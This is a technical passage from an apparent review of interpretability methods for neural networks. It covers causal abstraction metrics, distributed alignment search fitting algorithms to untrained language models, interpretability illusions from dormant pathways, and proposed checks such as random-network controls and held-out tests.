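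Sparsity is still useful for removing harmless connections, which account for much of the growth in the number of circuits. It works less well as evidence about which algorithm the network runs, since training doesn't necessarily favor the smallest one.

### Metrics tested against a known answer

If several explanations pass a test, the test may be too lenient. Méloux and colleagues suggested in the XOR paper that stricter tests might help, because IIA implements only part of causal abstraction. A later paper from the same group, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), compared more than 30 metrics on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level description is known. The systems include a compiled transformer that ranks numbers, a simulated gas and the MOS 6502 processor from the lesion experiments. Each is also paired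 with wrong descriptions or damaged systems, such as a 6502 with one register bit stuck at 0.

Metrics that only compare outputs, or only check what information is present, did not reliably separate correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Causal metrics did best, but not all of them did well. In six further experiments with a deliberately planted error, IIA detected only two of the errors. The only metrics to detect all six were the two versions of one that the study introduces, the causal abstraction error (CAE):

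$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(H_{\mathrm{do}(\nu)},\ \tau(N_{\mathrm{do}(\mu)})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is an intervention on the system $N$, and $\nu$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $H$. The map $\tau$ translates the system's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and $D$ measures the disagreement, which CAE averages over many interventions. Unlike IIA, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as final outputs. It also injects noise into the parts of the system that the algorithm leaves out, to check that they are irrelevant.

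One planted error shows that comparing outputs alone can miss a wrong algorithm. The system computes $m = 2x$ and then adds 3. The wrong algorithm computes $m = 3x$ and outputs $\tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. For $x = 3$, $m$ is 6 in the system and 9 in the algorithm, but both output 9. Their outputs also match after every interchange, so IIA is perfect. CAE detects the error because it compares the two values of $m$.

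Another error involves a hidden path. In the algorithm, the output copies $m$, but the system also outputs 1 if exactly one of two ignored variables, $a$ and $b$, is 1, which never happens in normal operation. Neither IIA nor CAE without the added noise detects this path. At most two of the ten benchmark systems have any ignored variables, so most of the evidence for the noise test comes from these small constructed cases.

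The verdict on $m = 3x$ also depends on the map $\tau$. The study fixes the map so that the algorithm's $m$ must equal the system's. If an analyst could instead set the algorithm's $m$ to 1.5 times the system's, the "wrong" algorithm would pass. This is the same kind of relabeling that separates the two XOR formulas. A flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE evaluates a given system, algorithm and map together and doesn't by itself rule out maps contrived to pass.

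The study tests whether metrics can distinguish valid descriptions from invalid ones, but doesn't require them to rank the valid ones. Ranking would make little sense for some systems. For example, the 6502 processor can be correctly described at the level of transistors, logic gates or instructions, and these descriptions are compatible.

The gas example comes closest to a comparison of rival hypotheses. The ideal gas law ignores the size of the particles and the forces between them, while the Van der Waals equation corrects for both. Van der Waals is the better description here because the simulated particles attract and repel each other. The CAE scores at low density were as follows, where 0 is perfect and anything up to 0.10 counts as valid.

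| Quantity predicted | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|
| pressure | 0.0231 | 0.0135 |
| volume | 0.0397 | 0.0520 |
| temperature | 0.0278 | 0.0435 |

Both laws pass, and Van der Waals, the better law, scores better only for pressure. Each score comes from ten samples, so the differences may be noise. The study describes Van der Waals as marginally more faithful across most conditions, but these scores don't support that.

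At higher densities, the metric separates the laws because the particles interact often enough for the two laws to make different predictions. The ideal gas law's error rises steadily, while the Van der Waals law's error stays below 0.05 for longer, but eventually both laws fail. Changing the conditions can't separate "at least one, and not both" from "not (both or neither)", because those two formulas make the same prediction after every interchange.

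## The alignment map: fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

The researchers who compared metrics on simulated systems could fix the map in advance because they already knew the right description of each system. Nobody knows the map for a trained network, so analysts search for one. The search can succeed even if the network can't do the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives the clearest case, a perfect fit between an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) and language models with random weights.

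### Learning a map from examples

The usual search method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and other researchers proposed. It has five steps.

1. The analyst picks an algorithm, one of its intermediate variables and a layer of the network, and decides how many coordinates of the re-described layer will stand for the variable.
2. They draw a base input and a source input, and perform the interchange in the algorithm. Its output is the target answer.
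3. They make the matching swap in the network, using the current map and its inverse.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the map, but not the network, to make the target answer more probable.
5. After many such pairs, the analyst computes IIA on pairs that were not part of the training.

In symbols, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_{\phi}\big(H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) \,\big|\, b, s\big)$$

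where $H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$ is the target answer for base $b$ and source $s$, and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the network gives an answer after a swap through the map $\phi$. The targets come from the algorithm, so the training data contain the right answers even if the network can't produce them. The loss also depends only on the final answer, so nothing checks directly that the copied coordinates encode the variable.

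The paper compares three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable has to match a group of neurons. This map has nothing to train, so the search adds neurons to the groups one at a time, choosing those that lower the loss most.

A linear map multiplies the activation vector by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates it and may also reflect it. This is the kind of map that DAS originally used. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activation vectors for the base and the source, and $P$ projects onto the subspace that stands for the variable, the swap produces

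$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$$

The swap adds part of the difference between the two vectors to the base vector, and the network's later layers have to turn the result into an answer.

The non-linear map is a small reversible neural network, meaning that its input can be recovered exactly from its output. Each layer splits its input into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and computes $u' = u + F(v)$ and then $v' = v + G(u')$. Subtracting $G(u')$ from $v'$ recovers $v$, and subtracting $F(v)$ from $u'$ then recovers $u$. This works for any functions $F$ and $G$, so the analyst can make the map more flexible by adding layers or widening them.

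### A map that does the algorithm's work

A non-linear map can do part of the computation that the analyst hopes to find in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example based on the earlier task with two pairs of shapes. The natural algorithm for that task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

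Their circuit instead computes the final answer, $d_2$, directly from all four shapes and copies it to the output. It also computes $d_1$, which is 1 if the first pair matches, but no part of the circuit uses $d_1$. No variable represents whether the second pair matches.

A map can keep $d_1$ and replace $d_2$ with a bit that is 1 if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. The new bit is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so the two coordinates now look like the algorithm's two variables.

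Suppose only the first pair matches in the base. Then $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$, and the map gives (1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from a source whose first pair doesn't match gives (0, 0). Because the second coordinate is 0, $d_1$ and $d_2$ must differ, so the inverse map sets $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 1$. The output is "true", as the algorithm predicts when neither pair matches.

Overwriting $d_1$ without the map would have changed nothing, because no later computation uses it. The swap works because the inverse map rewrites $d_2$, which is the answer. According to the algorithm, the circuit compares the two pairs, but the comparison happens inside the map. A linear map couldn't produce the new bit, because no weighted sum of two bits equals 1 when they match and 0 when they differ.

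### Theorem 1

The paper proves that such a fit almost always exists. Theorem 1 states that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network. The guarantee covers the swaps researchers use in practice, whose values come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps of the same kind.

| Assumption | Plain meaning | Where it holds or fails |
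|---|---|---|
| countable inputs | one could number all the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | holds for text and digital images, but not for arbitrary real numbers |
| injective layers | two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights; other networks can merge inputs |
| surjective layers | in every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes it the clear winner | can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though apparently seldom in practice |
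| matching order | the network has a separate neuron for each variable, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and a spare neuron in every layer | requires only enough depth and width |
| correct answers | the network solves the task on every input | fails for untrained networks |

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. For the network that adds three numbers and the algorithm that first adds the first two to get $S_1$, each input gets a code number, such as 135 for [1, 3, 5] and 456 for [4, 5, 6]. Different inputs produce different activations, so a map can send the activations for [1, 3, 5] to (135, 135) and those for [4, 5, 6] to (456, 456). The first coordinate stands for $S_1$, and the second is the spare.

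Copying the first coordinate from the source [4, 5, 6] into the base [1, 3, 5] gives (456, 135). No input produces this pair, so we can choose where the inverse map sends it. The pair identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's prediction, 14. We choose an activation vector for which the remaining layers output 14. The rival algorithm, which adds the last two numbers first, predicts 12, so its map sends the same pair to a vector that gives 12. Each algorithm therefore fits perfectly under its own map, regardless of how the network actually adds.

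If the inputs are countable, so are the pairs that swaps can create. When one answer scores clearly higher than the rest, a small change to the activation vector doesn't change the answer. The vectors that give any one answer therefore include a continuous region, which has uncountably many points, so there is always an unused vector for each swapped pair.

The injectivity assumption rules out networks that have discarded information the algorithm needs. Suppose a layer stores only the sum of the three numbers. It then has the same activations for [1, 3, 5] and [3, 3, 3], although $S_1$ is 4 for the first and 6 for the second. With [4, 5, 6] as the base, the algorithm predicts 10 for the first source and 12 for the second, but no map can produce different outputs from identical activations.

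The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that gradient descent will find it from a limited set of examples or that a map found this way will work on new inputs. The paper describes the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

The result creates what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. If analysts allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, every algorithm fits and the test is vacuous. In between, a more complex map gives a higher IIA, and no principle determines how much complexity is acceptable. Researchers who used probes had the same problem, since a powerful probe can compute a property itself. They proposed remedies such as penalties for complexity and tests of how much a probe can memorize, but according to the paper, they never settled the question.

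### Three algorithms for one equality task

The paper's experiments ask whether training can find such maps. One set uses a version of the two-pairs task, in which each of the four objects is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network is an MLP with three layers and 16 neurons per layer, and its accuracy is above 99%. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the inputs are real numbers. (A computer stores only finitely many numbers, which makes the inputs countable but also removes the unlimited supply of activation vectors that the proof needs.)

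There are three candidate algorithms:

- Work out whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair does, then compare the results.
- Work out only whether the first pair matches, and do the rest in a single step.
- Copy the first object into a variable, and do the rest in a single step.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that use matches dropped substantially in the third layer. An analyst who used only linear maps might conclude that the network computes the matches early and no longer keeps them separate by the third layer. With a 10-layer non-linear map, IIA was near its maximum in every layer.

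IIA alone can't show which of these results describes the network. The third layer may still contain the matches in a form that no rotation can isolate. Or it may represent the answer instead, with the map reconstructing the matches from whatever information remains, as in the circuit with $d_1$ and $d_2$.

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, which is roughly what guessing would give if the two possible answers are equally common. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too, and further experiments suggested that the hidden layers encode the first object. The paper's explanation is that the reversible network was too small to learn the map.

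The reversible network learned nearly perfect maps in every layer for two of the three algorithms, and the results for language models below were just as good. Geiger and colleagues write that it was "strikingly difficult" to identify the interventions in the experiments, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but this is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. The experiments therefore don't support the reassuring idea that the maps exist in theory but can't be learned in practice.

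The paper also fitted the first algorithm, which compares both pairs, to the first layer of the MLP at different stages of training. Before training, the most complex map already reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. An MLP with random weights doesn't solve the task, but its first layer still contains most or all of the information in the input, from which a flexible map can compute the matches itself. Later in training, simpler maps also reached high scores.

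### Language models that can't do the task

The language experiments use IOI, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB. The algorithm outputs the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. If an analyst swaps in the variable's value from an ABAB sentence, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" for the mango sentence instead of "Juana".

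The paper fitted this algorithm to the middle layer of Pythia models with 31M to 410M parameters. Only the 160M and 410M models learn the task during training. With non-linear maps, IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size. The algorithm also fitted the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, although less well than before training.

The 410M model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. The results at different stages of training depended on the map:

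| Map | Fit to the 410M model over training |
|---|---|
| non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| non-linear, 4 layers | similar, except for a noticeable dip at step 1,000 |
| non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect as training goes on |
| linear | roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |

The dip may come from a stage when the model mostly ignores context and predicts common words, which would leave the map little information to use.

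Theorem 1 doesn't explain the fit to untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task, and the proof needs that assumption. Applying a map and then its inverse without a swap returns the original activations, so the network gives its usual answer. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, so an untrained model that gets the sentence wrong will still get it wrong whichever map the analyst uses.

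The perfect scores must therefore come from pairs in which the two inputs differ. On those pairs, the swap creates a new activation vector, and the map has been trained so that this vector produces the right name. By the paper's definition, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network only if the two give the same output on every input. The untrained models fail that condition even with an IIA of 100%.

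An analyst can catch this error by reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA, as the paper does. But this wouldn't help with the trained equality network, which solves the task and fits the algorithms even in layers where the linear maps do much worse.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply is to keep the restriction to linear maps. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 adjustable numbers and can't compute whether two values are equal, so it can't carry out much of the algorithm itself. In the 410M model, the linear map fitted well only once the model had learned the task, as one would hope if the test measures the model rather than the map. Geiger and colleagues also mention a reason that neuroscientists give for using linear maps, which is that information a linear function can extract is probably easy for the next stage of the system to use.

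But a test limited to rotations can't find variables that the network encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe a case from Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. If the same symbol comes first and third, both copies lie on one line, perhaps as 100 units and 1 unit, which add up to 101. A rotation can isolate the line, but it can't replace the 100 without also replacing the 1. An analyst using only rotations would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't keep the positions separate.

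It is unclear how often this matters in large language models. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Some models encode the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane, so a linear map with two coordinates could swap one day for another. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* nevertheless counts the circular encoding as evidence against linear encoding.

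The restriction also has no independent justification yet. The close match between linear maps and the 410M model's accuracy inclines the researchers towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. A linear map can't provide that argument, because using one already assumes the hypothesis.

In the IOI experiments, IIA under a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map had learned part of the task. The paper also cites earlier studies in which methods of this kind scored above chance on random networks. Restricting the map to be linear doesn't pick out a single algorithm either, since several algorithms fit the small XOR networks without any map at all.

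### Testing on unseen inputs

Another reply is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those used to train it. A map that has found a variable the network uses should work wherever the network uses that variable, but a map that works like a lookup table has no entries for new inputs.

Whether an alignment map passes a held-out test depends on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The non-linear maps had high IIA on the paper's held-out pairs, even for untrained models, but IIA was low when the test sentences used none of the names in the training sentences. An analyst would therefore have accepted the map after splitting the sentences at random but rejected it after splitting them by name. The test is useful, but it requires the analyst to choose how to split the inputs, in addition to the other choices of inputs they already have to make.

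Failure on new inputs can also have two explanations. The map may have memorized the training names, or the network may handle the new inputs differently, as GPT-2 small seems to do with different templates for subject-verb agreement. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the second explanation with a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child then fails with arrows, they would conclude that the child has an internal variable for sameness, but one that applies only in a limited domain.

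The best evidence for this test comes from Huang and colleagues (2025), whose work Geiger and colleagues summarize. Huang and colleagues found that locating the causal variables helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task, including some that could mislead other prediction methods. For example, a language model might have to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Roughly, a model gets a variant right when it applies the algorithm it already uses to the new input.

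However, Huang and colleagues used only linear maps. Their results support combining a linear map with a test on new inputs, but don't show that the test alone would make non-linear maps trustworthy. That would require evidence that a flexible map fitted to a capable model carries over to new names, while the same kind of map fitted to an untrained model does not.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but use generalization to limit what it implies. They agree that if any map is allowed, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, a worry that philosophers had already raised about physical systems in general. They think such a map still gives control, because the analyst can use it to change the network's activations and get the output that the algorithm predicts. But the map may lack explanatory value. They argue that it offers nearly everything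 one could want for understanding one fixed behavior of one network, but that researchers almost always want to predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training.

This answer is reasonable for control, but it makes "the network implements the algorithm" a weak claim, because the same network can then implement many incompatible algorithms. The interesting question becomes which maps generalize. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and kinds of task, so they don't offer a general rule for choosing one.

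### Comparing with random networks

A third reply is to use the untrained network as a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn this control into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for the large number of comparisons.

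The test runs the same interpretability method on the trained network and on $B$ networks with the same architecture but random weights. If $k$ of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

With 99 random networks, the p-value is 0.01 if none match the trained network and 1 if all of them do.

Méloux and colleagues report results only for probes, where the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects look much smaller. Under the same test, the 8-layer map's high score on the trained 410M model would probably count for little, because the map also fits untrained models almost perfectly. A linear map would probably pass, because it fits the trained model far better than the untrained one.

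The test takes a lot of compute because each random network needs its own map, so 99 controls require training 99 more maps. Méloux and colleagues also call eliminating such false discoveries "a very low bar". Passing the test shows that training the network improved the fit, but not that the algorithm is the right one.

The verdict also depends on the size of the map. A 2-layer non-linear map fits the trained 410M model perfectly and the untrained one less well, so it could pass the control that the 8-layer map fails, for the same network and algorithm. To choose between these verdicts, the analyst would need to know how complex the map should be, which the control was supposed to make unnecessary.

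A random network is not always harder to fit than a trained one. The non-linear maps fitted the 31M and 70M models better before training than after it. The control would correctly reject the algorithm for these models, since they never learn the task. But the paper suggests that the fit got worse because the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for a map to extract the information it needs. The same could happen in a small model that had learned the task, and the control might then reject an algorithm that the model uses.

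## The patched direction: a variable that passes through an unused pathway

Restricting an alignment map to rotations keeps it from computing much of the algorithm itself. But swapping activations in the rotated basis can still produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this with a network of three hidden neurons.

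### Three neurons

The network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The neuron $h_1$ copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The output does depend on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is 0 on every input, so $y = h_3$.

This literature calls an interchange intervention on a direction subspace patching. For a base vector $h$, a source vector $h'$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the earlier formula for linear maps becomes

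$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching $h_3$ turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as it should be.

Now take the mixed direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Its value is $x/\sqrt{2}$ on the base and $x'/\sqrt{2}$ on the source, so the patch adds $(x' - x)/2$ to both $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$(x, 0, x) \;\rightarrow\; \Big(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\ x\Big), \qquad y = 2\cdot\tfrac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

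With base input 1 and source input 5, the patched vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 4 + 1 = 5. The output equals the source input for every pair, so the mixed direction has perfect IIA under the hypothesis that it stores the network's input. Yet the patch leaves $h_3$ at the base's value, which is 1 in this example.

The effect requires both neurons. Patching $h_1$ alone changes nothing because the output ignores it, and patching $h_2$ alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching along the mixed direction uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to switch on $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected, $h_2$ dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

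### An MLP between two groups of heads

They found something similar in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in layers 9 to 11 use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributes little.

This MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so the nullspace of its output weights has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the hidden activations along these disconnected directions has no effect on the layer's output.

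Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates, patching between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. A successful patch makes the model prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
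|---|---|---|
| whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| only the nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP removes almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole layer slightly helps the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its nullspace part is removed, even though that part has no effect by itself. $h_1$ and $h_2$ show the same pattern. The direction in the residual stream loses little of its effect in the equivalent test, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as the variable the model uses.

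They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This suggests that such directions exist because of the layer's position in the network, regardless of what it has learned. They expect to find one in every MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

The second experiment tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that, when patched, could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again vanished without the direction's nullspace component, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing.

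This may explain why ROME edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found. ROME overwrites a fact by making a simple change to one MLP layer's output weights. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction. They scored the interventions from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model is certain of the new answer). Without the direction's nullspace part, every score was below 0.001. An edit can legitimately use a dormant pathway, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success is then poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

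### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and call the phenomenon "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers write to, and nothing keeps those directions out of the nullspace of the later weights, so a good explanation will usually have a nullspace part. This team includes researchers who developed DAS and is not the one that compared circuits across templates.

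The example is $h_3$ itself. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. The nullspace check would therefore reject the one neuron that carries the input's effect to the output.

The 20% depends on whether the direction is rescaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch gives exactly 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The mixed direction also gives exactly 5 after rescaling, and it keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling, so the check fails to favor $h_3$ over the mixed direction under either convention. This network's output reads only one direction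 of the hidden layer, so a full-length patch along that direction always replaces the answer. The check can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also describe the network in rotated coordinates. If $a = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$, then

$$y = \sqrt{2}\,a + \sqrt{2}\,b + h_3 = x - x + x$$

Patching $a$ replaces the first $x$ and gives $x' - x + x = x'$. In this description, the mixed direction is an ordinary variable, and $b$ normally cancels its effect. Both descriptions are correct, and Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in this small example. They doubt that GPT-2 can be described the same way, because that would require features that almost exactly cancel in one MLP layer after another, which they think is unlikely.

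Wu and colleagues judge how faithfully an algorithm describes a network by how well it lets them control the network's output, measured with IIA. If several algorithms reach 100%, the framework isn't meant to distinguish between them. By this standard, the mixed direction is a legitimate discovery.

The MLP direction in GPT-2 also fails this standard. Patching it flips 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They distrust the logit difference because a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of that difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so three patches that each remove about half of the difference would flip the prediction. The measurements are not in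 dispute. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

Their objection to the facts experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it only had to implement "return the source's answer", and it would probably fail on other facts. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say in the conference version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply. But overfitting can't explain the effect in the three-neuron network, where the patch works on every pair of inputs.

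### Activations that never occur

It is still an open question whether the vector (3, 2, 1) can be evidence about a network whose hidden vectors always have the form $(x, 0, x)$. Wu and colleagues say that researchers should study the variation that inputs actually produce, and that interchange interventions stay within it by construction. Here the patched vector falls outside that variation, although the base and source vectors are within it.

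An analyst could refuse to count any vector that no input produces. This would also rule out patching $h_3$, since (1, 0, 5) never occurs either. That vector is even farther from the nearest natural vector than (3, 2, 1) is (2.83 compared with 2.45). Unnatural combinations can also be useful, as in the XOR networks, where they distinguished gate labels that agree on every real input.

A milder rule would require each neuron to stay within its usual range. The value $h_3 = 5$ occurs when the input is 5, but $h_2 = 2$ never occurs, so $h_3$ passes and the mixed direction fails. In the rotated coordinates, however, the patched values of $a$, $b$ and $h_3$ each occur on some input, so the mixed direction passes. The analyst must therefore also choose which coordinates count as the network's real parts. Neurons are a reasonable choice in an MLP, where a non-linear function acts on each one separately,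 but the residual stream has no such obvious set.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that unnatural activations are common. Suppose the natural activations fill a disk of radius $r$. Patching the vertical coordinate of the disk's highest point into its rightmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the disk. In their experiments, DAS, sparse autoencoders and mean-difference patching (adding the average difference between two classes) all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

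Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their constructed circuits, mean-difference patching changes an input's classification from B to A, but for one of the two kinds of B input it does so only through a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. In an extension of this circuit, the same patch gives A in one context and a third class, C, in another, so an analyst who tested only the first context would miss the C output. They stress that the harm depends on the claim, because the patch is good evidence that one can steer the circuit to A but bad evidence about how the circuit normally gets there.

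Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy. When DAS learns its map, they add a penalty that pulls each patched vector towards the average of natural vectors that have the intended variable values. In a synthetic task, this reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering IIA. It would also help with the three neurons, since (5, 0, 5), the natural vector for an input of 5, is closer to (1, 0, 5) than to (3, 2, 1). But they warn that smaller shifts don't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

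### Checks with planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested possible methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit fires only when its input exceeds the highest value that input reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the unit doesn't affect ordinary behavior. After a patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If a successful patch then failed, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

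Distance from the natural activations at the patched site was a poor guide to whether a successful patch used the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at ranking wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The wrong-mechanism patches therefore tended to be closer to natural activations, as (3, 2, 1) is. The size of the edit is no better a guide. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two natural vectors.

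Liu and Chen instead propose a test that reruns the patched model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons out of range. These high scores are partly a result of the test's design, because for some of the pathways it almost repeats the operation that defined the right label. When they spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one within its usual range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also checks combinations of neurons did better on some models but still scored only 0.48 on the pronoun task in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

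DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity during training cut that share to under 5%. These figures show what DAS does when a strong hidden pathway is available, but they don't measure how often real networks contain one.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on out-of-range neurons. In the Qwen model, when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions where the genuine signal probably lies, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons.

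The low rates are consistent with the prediction that illusory directions are widespread in MLP layers, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions. The downstream test could also miss the direction in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP. That direction makes the layer write to a part of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, so every later neuron could stay within its usual range.

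*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses a simpler comparison, patching the whole site as well as the direction. If patching the direction has an effect and patching the whole site has none, as in the layer-8 MLP, the network doesn't normally produce that effect there. This can't be the only test, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than its whole site, removing 140.7% of the logit difference compared with 123.6%. The comparison also can't detect the problem in the three-neuron network. Because the site includes $h_3$, patching all three neurons gives $x'$, the same result as patching the mixed direction.

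## Methods that fix no task in advance

Every test described so far starts with something the analyst wrote, usually a set of prompts and an algorithm for them. Several groups have tried to keep the interventions and drop the task. Some require an algorithm to match the network on every input. Others let a program work out the algorithm, or sort the prompts by how the network handles them. A newer approach splits up the network's weights, using only ordinary text as data.

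### Holding under every input distribution

The simplest way to stop an analyst from picking convenient inputs is to require an algorithm to fit no matter how often each input occurs. The idea predates its use on neural networks. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition, called an exact transformation, for when a simple causal model describes a detailed one. The analyst supplies a probability distribution over each model's inputs, along with a state map and an intervention map, which translate the detailed model's states and interventions into those of the simple model. The condition holds if translating the result of an intervention on the detailed model always gives the same distribution of outcomes as applying the translated intervention to the simple model.

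Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found that unrelated models can satisfy this condition. For example, suppose one model adds numbers and another plays chess, each has a distribution with all its probability on one input, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, under a state map that sends every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches. The two-component network had a milder version of this problem, since restricting its inputs to $x = +1$ gave both alignments a perfect IIA.

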